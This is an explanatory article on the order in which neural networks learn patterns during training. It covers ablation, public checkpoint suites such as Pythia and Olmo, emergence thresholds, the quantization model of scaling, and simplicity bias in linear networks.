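# Learning order in neural networks and what it contributes to explaining them

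## What it means to study a network through its training

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples and changing them a little each time, so that the outputs come closer to the desired ones. Networks learn some patterns early in training and others much later, and researchers call this sequence the learning order. Learning order is part of training dynamics, the study of how a network's weights, internal activity and behaviour change during training.

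Most research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks treats a trained model as static and examines what its parts do at a single moment, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The training run that produced the model is a further source of evidence, but until recently few people outside the large laboratories could look at it.

### How training works

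Training usually begins from random weights. The designers choose a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss (how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly) and moves the weight a short way downhill:

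new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small constant that sets the length of the step. For example, a network with one weight multiplies its input by that weight. If the desired output for the input 2 is 6 and the loss is the squared error, a starting weight of 1 gives an output of 2, a loss of 16 and a slope of −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The right weight is 3, and each step brings the weight closer without reaching it, with the steps shrinking as the error shrinks.

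Training a real network does the same for millions or billions of weights at once, using a different small batch of examples at each step. Each step adjusts the weights in response to the network's current errors, so what the network can already do affects what the step changes, which is why the history of training is worth studying.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the network's weights at one moment of training. Anyone can load it to test the network as it was then. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights, and a neuron that does a certain job in one run may have no counterpart in the other.

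### What there is to explain inside a network

The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A neuron is the unit that computes one of these sums and applies the function to it, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. After training ends, activations still vary with the input, but the weights stay fixed.

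Most language models today use a design called the transformer, which alternates blocks of neurons with attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour, in which the heads route and combine information and the neuron blocks often transform it or retrieve facts. Both add their outputs to a running total that later layers read. A researcher can split this total into the contributions of its parts, which makes the transformer easier to analyze.

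A component is any part of a network to which a researcher might attribute a behaviour, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers began studying directions because single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as an abstract, task-relevant property of an input, the result of applying some function to that input. The colour of an object in a picture is a feature, and so is whether a sentence contains the word "cake". A feature's representation is the activity inside the network that tracks it. Barez and colleagues instead use "feature" for the internal structure itself, so readers have to check which meaning a paper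 uses.

Lampinen and colleagues also supply an example small enough to keep in mind throughout. The input is a string of 32 bits, each 0 or 1. The network has four layers of neurons, no attention heads, and two outputs. One output should give the value of one particular bit, A. The other should say whether the sum of four other bits, W, X, Y and Z, is odd:

easy feature = A

hard feature = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

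"Mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2, which is 1 for odd sums and 0 for even ones. If A is 1 and the four bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the easy answer is 1, and the hard answer is also 1 because the four bits add up to 3. The remaining 27 bits are noise that the network must learn to ignore. Each feature has its own output, so the two matter equally to the task, but in training the network gets the easy answer right first.

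### Three questions that sound alike

Suppose a researcher examines a trained network and finds a neuron that is active whenever W + X + Y + Z is odd. The researcher can ask what the neuron does now, why the network has it, and which training examples produced it. People casually call answering any of these questions "explaining the neuron", but each requires different evidence.

A researcher can learn what the neuron does now from the finished weights alone, by feeding in strings, watching the activation, interfering with it and seeing which output changes. To explain why the network has the neuron, the researcher has to know when in training it began to track the sum, what it did before that, and whether a run with another seed would have led to the same arrangement. The question about examples is which strings, if missing from the training data, would have left the network without this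 neuron.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*, which argues that a science of AI must study training dynamics. They write that asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input is useful, for instance to companies that must vouch for a product. But they consider it scientifically limited compared with asking why the model developed the behaviour, because an account of the training process can apply to any model the process produces, not just to one set of weights.

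The best illustration from Biderman and colleagues is a case where researchers confused what neurons respond to with why a network has them. Some networks that sort inputs into classes contain selective neurons, which activate for one particular class. These looked like promising units of explanation because each seemed to stand for one thing. Later work found that they harmed the network's performance, and a 2023 study showed that they were left over from early training. Researchers had correctly described what the neurons responded to, but were wrong to infer from this that the network had them because they helped.

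The opposite mistake is to assume that a component that arose early in training to do one job still does that job at the end.

Component attribution assigns responsibility for a behaviour to parts of the network, while data attribution assigns it to training examples. In principle, one could settle a question of data attribution by removing an example, retraining from scratch and comparing the two networks, but doing this for each example in a large dataset would take too much computation. Barez and colleagues sort the practical alternatives into two families. Some methods search the training text for passages that match the model's output word for word. Others use the slopes from gradient descent to estimate how the weights, and through them a prediction, would shift if one example had counted slightly more. Neither family shows where in the network an example has its effect. Component attribution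 can locate the neuron that tracks the odd sums, but it doesn't explain how that neuron arose.

### Ablation, with two components

The basic tool of component attribution is ablation: remove a component's activity, or replace it with some reference value, and see how the behaviour changes. The effect of a component is then

effect = score of the intact network − score with the component ablated

This looks like a clean measure of responsibility. An invented case with two components shows where it becomes difficult.

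Suppose components P and Q both feed the output for the hard feature. Each contributes 2 on a string with an odd sum and 0 on a string with an even sum. The output is "odd" when the total exceeds a threshold, which is 1 in one network and 3 in another. Ablating a component sets its contribution to 0. Half of all strings have an odd sum, so a network that always outputs "even" scores 50%.

| What the researcher ablates | Accuracy, threshold 1 | Accuracy, threshold 3 |
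|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| P only | 100% | 50% |
| Q only | 100% | 50% |
| P and Q | 50% | 50% |

P and Q compute the same thing in both networks. With the low threshold, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. With the high threshold, ablating either one alone destroys the whole ability, so each seems responsible for all of it, and their measured contributions add up to twice the actual ability.

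A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with everything else disabled. P and Q are each sufficient but not necessary when the threshold is 1, and each necessary but not sufficient when it is 3. In real networks, researchers often test whole circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a computation. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. It typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour, partly because many behaviours run along several redundant pathways, as in the network with the low threshold.

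Ablation also tests a network only at the moment someone performs it. Suppose that P began to track odd sums early in training and Q came to duplicate it much later. The two are indistinguishable in the finished network, and the table would be the same if Q had come first. Barez and colleagues make a related point about induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by attending to what followed its earlier occurrence. Ablating such a head in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Establishing that requires observing training or intervening in it.

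### Why public checkpoints mattered

Anyone can train the 32-bit network, save as many checkpoints as they like and start again with another seed. Large language models cost far more to train. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of its 32-billion-parameter model (parameters are essentially weights) at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at market rates. Few academic groups can afford that once, let alone for several seeds, so they depend on someone else having saved and published the intermediate weights.

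Before 2023, hardly anybody released checkpoints, the weights saved during training, in a usable form. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compared the model families then in common use by the number of checkpoints available for every model in the family. GPT-2 and T5 had one each, OPT had two, BLOOM eight and GPT-Neo thirty. The paper's own suite, also called Pythia, has 154. It contains 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on a large public collection of English text and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. The team saved the weights at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. The closely spaced early checkpoints show changes that an evenly spaced series would miss.

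The Pythia models were trained on their data in the same order at every size, and the team published a tool that reconstructs which text went into each step. A researcher can therefore run one test on all 154 checkpoints of a model, note where the score rises, and look up what text the model had been trained on by then. The Pythia paper reports that in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on certain tasks began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text only after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of the run. Researchers could have found the correlation from the final weights alone, but not when it arose.

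The Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), have extended this practice to larger and more capable systems. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the training data and all intermediate checkpoints for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar, more recent release: a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one piece of text, with checkpoints from every major stage of training. Learning order is harder to interpret in these newer models. Olmo 3, for example, was trained in successive stages on different data, and the later stages concentrated on material such as mathematics, code and long documents. If a mathematical skill appears late in such a run, the skill may be hard, or the relevant text may simply have come late. Pythia's models are older and weaker, but they make these two explanations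 easier to separate because they were trained on one collection throughout.

Most models with public weights come with much less than this. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish fully open releases such as theirs from "open-weights" models, whose developers publish the final checkpoint but not the training data or intermediate stages. The leading commercial models appear to be more closed still. Ai2, which has a stake in openness, writes that in closed systems the intermediate results of training never leave the organisation, though this is a general description and not a survey of each company's practice. It is consistent with the evidence on learning order in language models, which comes overwhelmingly from open models of modest size. Outsiders mostly cannot check whether the largest commercial systems learn in the same order.

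Even where the checkpoints exist, it is not settled whether knowing what a network learned first improves an explanation of the finished network or distorts it. Naomi Saphra, a researcher who works on training dynamics, argued in 2023 that one can fully understand a model's internals only in the light of their development, and that analyzing only the final checkpoint risks mistaking the function or origin of what it finds. The example of the selective neurons supports her view. But if whatever a network learns first also has a larger effect on its internal activity, as the 32-bit example will suggest, then a researcher who looks inside may mistake an effect of learning order for a sign of importance.

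## When a skill counts as learned, and the order found in language models

The network in the 32-bit example learns the easy feature before the hard one. Establishing that order requires a rule for when a feature counts as learned, because accuracy usually rises over many steps and sometimes falls back. Researchers usually fix a level of performance and define a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which the network passes that level. They set the level in two ways, and the choice can reverse the order in which tasks emerge.

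### Two thresholds, two orders

An absolute threshold is one fixed accuracy, such as 0.5, for every task and model. A relative threshold is a fraction, such as half, of the best score a given model ever reaches on a given task. In the invented example below, one model's accuracy levels off at 0.55 on task A and 0.95 on task B.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
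| Accuracy on B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

With the absolute threshold of 0.5, B emerges at checkpoint 3 and A at checkpoint 5. With the relative threshold, A emerges at checkpoint 2, when it passes 0.275, and B at checkpoint 3, when it passes 0.475. The two thresholds give opposite orders, and both are valid, because the model gets halfway to its best score on A sooner but becomes dependable on B sooner.

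Both rules have weaknesses. An absolute threshold mixes up how early a model learns a task with how well it ends up doing it. If accuracy on A had levelled off at 0.49, A would never have emerged, however early the improvement came. A relative threshold can be too easy to pass. If a model's best score on a true-or-false task is 0.9, a threshold of half that score is 0.45, which a model can pass by guessing because guessing gets half the questions right.

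### Ages of acquisition

The relative rule follows earlier research on how children learn words. That research used parents' reports of which words their children produced, and defined a word's age of acquisition as the age at which 50% of children produce it. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Chang and Bergen, applied the idea to language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The surprisal of a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Chang and Bergen counted a word as acquired when its average surprisal had fallen halfway from chance level to its lowest value in training. They found that a word's age of acquisition depended heavily on how often it occurs.

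Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, then followed one million tokens, each in its own context, through five training runs of a model with 124 million parameters, saving 222 checkpoints per run. More frequent tokens were again learned earlier. The models were also less likely to "forget" them, meaning that the tokens' surprisal was less likely to rise again over a long stretch of training. Emergence times don't measure forgetting because they mark only the first crossing.

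Their rule is more lenient than it sounds. The models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so chance-level surprisal is about 15.6 bits. A token that ends up at 2 bits counts as acquired at 8.8 bits. A token that never gets below 10 bits counts as acquired at 12.8 bits, when the model gives it a probability of only about 1 in 7,000.

The order was nonetheless much the same from run to run. Ages of acquisition in different runs had a correlation of 0.84. Many tokens also showed sudden rises and falls in surprisal, which tended to recur in all five runs. The typical token's surprisal curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

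### Why the average loss hides the order

The loss averaged over all text shows almost none of this. It falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, without visible jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation of how a smooth curve can consist of abrupt gains. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more text than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first. If one ranks the quanta by how often they are needed, the frequency of the one at rank k follows a power law:

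frequency of quantum k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount on the text that needs it. After the model has learned the first n quanta, the loss still to be removed is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others, which gives approximately

average loss = lowest possible loss + constant × n^(−α)

This is a smooth curve, even though each quantum is learned all at once. To relate it to training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that a quantum needed half as often takes twice as many steps to learn. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum is needed about 1/25 as often as the first and takes about 25 times as long to learn, and the hundredth takes about 630 times as long as the first. The many small gains are so spread out over training that none of them stands out in the average.

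They tested the idea on a task closely related to the hard feature in the 32-bit example. A small network with one hidden layer had to learn 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd. Additional bits identified the subtask. Some subtasks were much more common than others, following the power law above. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, roughly in order from the most common subtask to the least, and the overall loss fell smoothly.

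That experiment shows that the mechanism can work on data built to suit it. The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply from one size to the next, but on most it improved at several sizes. To explain this, they suppose that most tokens depend on many quanta. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run per size.

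Other theorists dispute the quantization model's account of learning order. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which derives the power law from a model of the data, networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training. If so, the assumption that learning time depends only on frequency may be wrong. Michaud and colleagues suggest that quanta may depend on one another, in which case a common skill could come late because the network must learn other skills first.

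### Finding the hidden gains

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA for finding such gains without deciding in advance which skills to look for. One example can need several skills, so grouping examples whose losses fall at the same time, on the assumption that they need the same skill, is unreliable. In the sum 358 + 267 = 625, the model gets the tens digit by adding 5, 6 and the 1 carried from the units. If it learns to add tens at one time and to carry at another, the loss on that digit combines both gains.

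POLCA separates them by looking at how the weights moved. One can split the movement in a training step into parts along different directions, just as one can split a walk to the north-east into a northward part and an eastward part. The team chose directions along which the loss is most sharply curved. For each example and each direction, they calculated

change in loss ≈ slope of the loss along the direction × distance moved along it

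and added a correction for the curvature. Summed over training, this gives every example a separate loss curve for each direction. POLCA then groups examples with similar curves.

One test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves produced groups that matched digit positions, but carries made up only 51% of the best group for carrying. With POLCA, they made up 97%. About 36% of POLCA's groups improved most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

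In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, many of the groups matched grammatical constructions, though the researchers chose the labels partly by hand. For each direction, they also excluded about half the tokens because the loss on them rose along it, so the groups contain only tokens whose loss fell. It is unclear whether the method would work on large models, because it needs a lot of computation and very frequent measurements. The team measured every 20 steps in the arithmetic run, while most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

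### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

A sudden gain can also come from the way a researcher scores the answers. The dispute over this began with comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such jumps might only be an effect of the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument as saying that scores such as exact match jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) attributes the effect to raising a steadily growing number to a power and looking at only a few points on the curve.

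The same thing can happen during a single training run. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p. Exact match gives credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting one token right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all five right | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

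When an answer counts as correct only if every token is right, steady progress on the individual tokens looks like a long failure followed by a quick success. This scoring also changes when a skill appears to emerge. If each token is correct with probability p, and a skill counts as learned once the chance of a fully correct answer exceeds 0.5, a one-token answer passes when p exceeds 0.5, but a five-token answer passes only when p exceeds 0.87. A model can therefore seem to learn one task later than another just because that task has longer answers.

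Critics of the mirage argument reply that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some smooth metrics don't measure the ability in question. The probability of the correct option in a multiple-choice question can rise without the model getting any better at telling it from the wrong ones. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so that lower is better, has a similar flaw. Suppose each question has four options and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average. A model that always spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

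According to the loss-perspective paper, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), abilities appear when training loss reaches a tipping point, and "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that jumps in performance remain under the alternative metrics in several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

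The curves for individual tokens are better evidence here, because surprisal is continuous and gives partial credit. Chang and colleagues still found sudden changes, in the same places across five separate runs, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump, but it can't explain the changes in these curves. For learning order, the timing of a gain matters more than its sharpness, and scoring remains a problem for measuring timing even if some jumps are real.

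### The implicit curriculum

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether language models share a learning order. They propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that during training on general text, skills emerge in a stable order that is similar across models, and combined skills emerge after the skills they combine. A curriculum is usually a deliberate ordering of the training examples. They call this one implicit because nobody arranged the examples to teach the skills in sequence.

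Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, putting a verb into its "-ing" form, translating a word, naming a country's capital and doing arithmetic. They also made 38 composite tasks, mostly by chaining simple ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" takes both the "-ing" form and capital letters. They scored every answer by exact match. The models came from four open families (Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360) and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The team tested about 20 checkpoints of each, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training.

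Copying came first, along with simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, then word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step arithmetic and many of the composite tasks came last or not at all.

To compare two models, the team ranked the tasks by emergence time in each and calculated the correlation between the rankings. With an absolute threshold of 80% accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The lowest correlation was between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model. Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models trained on very different mixtures of prose and code, had a correlation of 0.87.

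The table of correlations covers ten models, which make 45 pairs, although the paper gives the number of models as nine. The additional model is Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, which is missing from the paper's description of the models it used. A separate comparison of thresholds in the appendix does use nine models, which make 36 pairs.

A correlation of 0.81 is high, but some of it may not reflect the order in which models acquire skills. The team put all the tasks that a model never learned into one group at the end of its ranking. Two models that fail at the same tasks therefore agree more, even if they learned the other tasks in different orders. Scores on many tasks that involve spelling words backwards stayed at zero throughout. Exact-match scoring may also increase the agreement, since every model has to produce the same long answers on the same tasks.

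The evidence on composites is more mixed than the paper's introduction suggests. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in three before both. Ties count in favour of the hypothesis, and with only 20 checkpoints, ties are likely.

Composites can also be expected to come late because the model has to get every step right. If it has an independent 80% chance of getting each of two steps right, it gets both right only 64% of the time. It will then pass any fixed threshold later on the composite than on the parts, whether or not it builds the composite skill from the simpler ones. The exceptions may be more informative, but they too could result from how the skills were tested. All three cases in which a composite came before both its parts involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task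 uses whole sentences, while the composites use single words, which may be easier.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal activity reveals when it learned a task. For each task, they averaged the activity at the end of the prompt over questions the model answered correctly. The resulting list of numbers, called a task vector, represents what the model is doing when it performs the task. They hid the learning curve of one composite task and predicted it from the curves of the others, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. Across models, the predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in the hidden curves, as measured by R².

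These figures measure whether a predicted curve has the right shape, but its height can still be wrong. When the team used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error in accuracy grew by 0.135, although the R² improved in two models. The method can't yet forecast a training run, because predicting a task's accuracy at some step requires the accuracy of the other tasks at that same step, as well as a model that can already do the task well enough to yield a vector.

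### What the choice of threshold does to the claim

The agreement between models depends on the absolute threshold. In the appendix, Liu and colleagues repeat the comparison with four definitions of emergence:

| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
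| half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

For Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B, the correlation is 0.72 under the first definition and 0.09 under the third. Liu and colleagues argue that the relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model can reach half its best score early without being able to do the task in any useful sense. They suggest that an absolute threshold marks when the underlying computation starts to work.

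That defence is partly convincing. The relative rule goes wrong on tasks a model never does well and on true-or-false questions, as described above, so some of the drop in agreement is probably noise. But the absolute rule has the opposite bias, because it gives a late date to any task the model ends up mediocre at. If the same tasks were hard for every model, absolute thresholds would show a common order even if each model began improving at the tasks in a different order.

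The five runs that Chang and colleagues compared help explain the difference, because they gave a correlation of 0.84 even with a relative rule. The runs shared an architecture and a dataset and ended with nearly the same surprisal on each token, so the relative threshold was almost the same in every run. The models in the implicit curriculum study end up at very different levels. The three Pythia models in the appendix, which share their data, still have correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 when the threshold is half of each model's best. Looking only at tasks that every model eventually masters, where the two rules nearly coincide, could clarify this further.

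The evidence so far supports the claim that open models of this size tend to reach a useful level of accuracy on these tasks in a similar order. This claim is narrower than the hypothesis, and the evidence does not establish that the models start learning the tasks in the same order.

### Agreement between seeds

Each model in that comparison was trained only once, so the comparison can't show how much of the order is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing evidence, with nine more training runs for each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, each size has ten seeds.

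The broad timetable was nearly the same in all 50 runs. Around step 1,000 the models stopped answering test questions at random, which is about when induction heads form. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity. These classifiers improved rapidly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then mostly levelled off, except in the smallest models. Only two runs ended with clearly unusual accuracy, both of 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training.

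The individual answers varied much more. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. So two models can improve on the same schedule, reach about the same accuracy and still get different questions right. Chang and colleagues likewise found that their runs were most alike early on, when the models were mainly predicting common tokens, and then drifted apart before converging again.

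The step numbers also show that the implicit curriculum study's checkpoints are too far apart to order the skills that appear early in training. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so step 10,000 comes after roughly 20 billion tokens. The study spreads some 20 checkpoints over as much as a trillion tokens, so most of this early phase falls before the second or third checkpoint.

PolyPythias doesn't settle whether models trained from different seeds learn skills in the same detailed order either, because it tracked broad phases and benchmark scores and did not rank tasks by emergence time. Chance may matter most for skills that a model only just manages to learn. Biderman and colleagues point to research in which models close to an emergence threshold split into groups that used different internal mechanisms and handled new cases differently. For such a skill, the emergence time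 in one run may be a poor guide to when or how the next run will learn it.

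## What makes a pattern simple, and why simple patterns are learned first

Researchers usually explain learning order by saying that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency they call simplicity bias. This explanation is circular if "simple" only means "learned early", so it needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on when a network learned the pattern, such as one calculated from the data before training.

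Psychologists faced a similar circle when they asked why people form some categories, such as dogs, more readily than others, such as red things that cannot swim. An influential proposal was that natural categories are tight clusters of items that share many features. But one has to know which features matter to pick out the members, and one has to know the members to find out which features matter. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, avoid the circle with a standard matrix calculation that finds both at once from a table of items and their features. For separate categories hidden in random noise, they derive a coherence score:

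coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × (items in category × features in category) / √(all items × all features)

The signal-to-noise ratio reflects how much more often the category's features occur in its members than elsewhere. A simple network fails to learn a category that scores 1 or less. Above 1, the network learns the category better as the score rises. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 and the data contain 1,000 items and 1,600 features. A category of 40 items sharing 40 features scores 1.26, so the network can learn it, but a category of 30 items sharing 30 features scores 0.71, so it can't. Every number in the formula is available before training, so the prediction can be made in advance and could prove wrong.

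### Five ways to measure simplicity

The strength of a pattern is how closely the answer follows a weighted sum of the inputs.

The order of a statistic is the number of parts of the input it combines. In a picture, a mean involves one pixel at a time, a covariance involves two (whether they tend to be bright together), and higher moments involve three or more. In text, the equivalents are the frequencies of single words (unigrams), neighbouring pairs (bigrams) and runs of three (trigrams).

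Fourier frequency describes how rapidly a function's value changes as its input changes. One can write a function as a sum of waves. A smooth function needs mostly long waves, which have low frequencies, and a jagged one also needs short waves. Neural networks tend to learn the low frequencies first, a tendency called spectral bias.

Another measure of simplicity is the size of the smallest network that can compute the function. Finally, availability is how prominent a feature is in the input, regardless of how well it predicts the answer. In a photograph, the background colour is more available than the shape of a small tag, even if both identify the object equally well.

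The 32-bit example, in which one output gives the bit A and the other says whether W + X + Y + Z is odd, compares as follows:

| Measure | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: best correlation with a weighted sum of the bits | 1 | 0 |
| Order: bits one has to consider jointly | 1 | 4 |
| Fourier frequency | answer changes only if A flips | answer changes if any of four bits flips |
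| Smallest network | one unit | several units |
| Availability | one bit | four bits, each as large as A |

Availability hardly distinguishes the two features, because all the bits are the same size. The easy feature is simpler by all the other measures, so the example supports simplicity bias in a broad sense but can't show which measure the bias follows.

### Why strong correlations come first

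Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) give the clearest account of how a pattern's strength affects when it is learned, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They studied linear networks, in which each layer only computes weighted sums. Two linear layers can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, but they learn differently.

Take a single input x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a target y. The strength s is the average of x × y. The network multiplies x by a weight v and then by a weight w, so its overall response is a = v × w. The squared error is lowest when a equals s. If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the weights change at these rates:

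rate of change of v = w × (s − a) / T

rate of change of w = v × (s − a) / T

T is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other one, so while both are near zero, neither can grow quickly. If they start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

rate of change of a = 2a(s − a) / T

With a₀ as the starting value of a, the solution is

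a(t) = s·exp(2st/T) / (exp(2st/T) − 1 + s/a₀)

For example, the table compares a pattern of strength 4 with one of strength 1 when T = 1 and a₀ = 0.001. It shows how much of each pattern the network has learned, as a percentage of its final value.

| Time | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 4 | 1% | 43% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Strength 1 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |

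The network is halfway to learning the stronger pattern at about t = 1.04 and the weaker one at about t = 3.45. Both curves stay nearly flat for a long time, then rise fast. For the stronger pattern, a grows at a rate of about 0.008 at the start and 8 at the halfway point, a thousand times faster, though the data and learning rate are the same. Smaller starting weights lengthen the flat stretch. With a₀ at one millionth, the halfway times become 1.90 and 6.91.

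Singular value decomposition, the matrix calculation mentioned above, splits the correlations between a real dataset's many inputs and outputs into separate patterns. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs and has its own strength. The formula holds exactly for each pattern only if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights are arranged so that the patterns don't interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues found that it was still a good approximation in simulations that started from small random weights. A network with a nonlinear function, trained on the same 32 items, followed similar curves, but they warn that the similarity probably depends on the task.

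In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues apply the formula to a small dataset of living things. The distinction between animals and plants explains more of the data than the distinction between birds and fish, so it has a greater strength and the network learns it first. Partway through training, the network increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon are animals and associates flying with animals. This prediction weakens once the network separates fish from birds. A network can get temporarily worse at one fact because it is reducing its total error as fast as it can.

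This result requires more than one layer. Saxe and colleagues show that in a network with one linear layer, every pattern approaches its final value at the same relative speed. With the same numbers as before, both patterns are half learned at about t = 0.69, so a relative threshold shows no order. An absolute threshold still shows one, because the strong pattern reaches a response of 0.5 at t = 0.13 and the weak one at t = 0.69.

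The assumption that all inputs are equally variable also removes differences in availability. Multiplying x by 3 and changing nothing else restores one. The correlation between x and the target stays the same, but the initial slope of the loss is three times as steep. From the same starting weights, a two-layer network is halfway through learning the pattern of strength 1 at about t = 0.97 instead of 3.45. A one-layer network speeds up more, learning nine times as fast. Availability can therefore change the order in which features are learned, even when they predict the answer equally well.

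### Plateaus in nonlinear networks

When v and w are both zero, the slope of the loss is also zero, although the loss is far from its minimum. This is a saddle point, like a mountain pass that is level at the top but slopes down on either side. A network that starts near one leaves it slowly, which is why the learning curve has a plateau.

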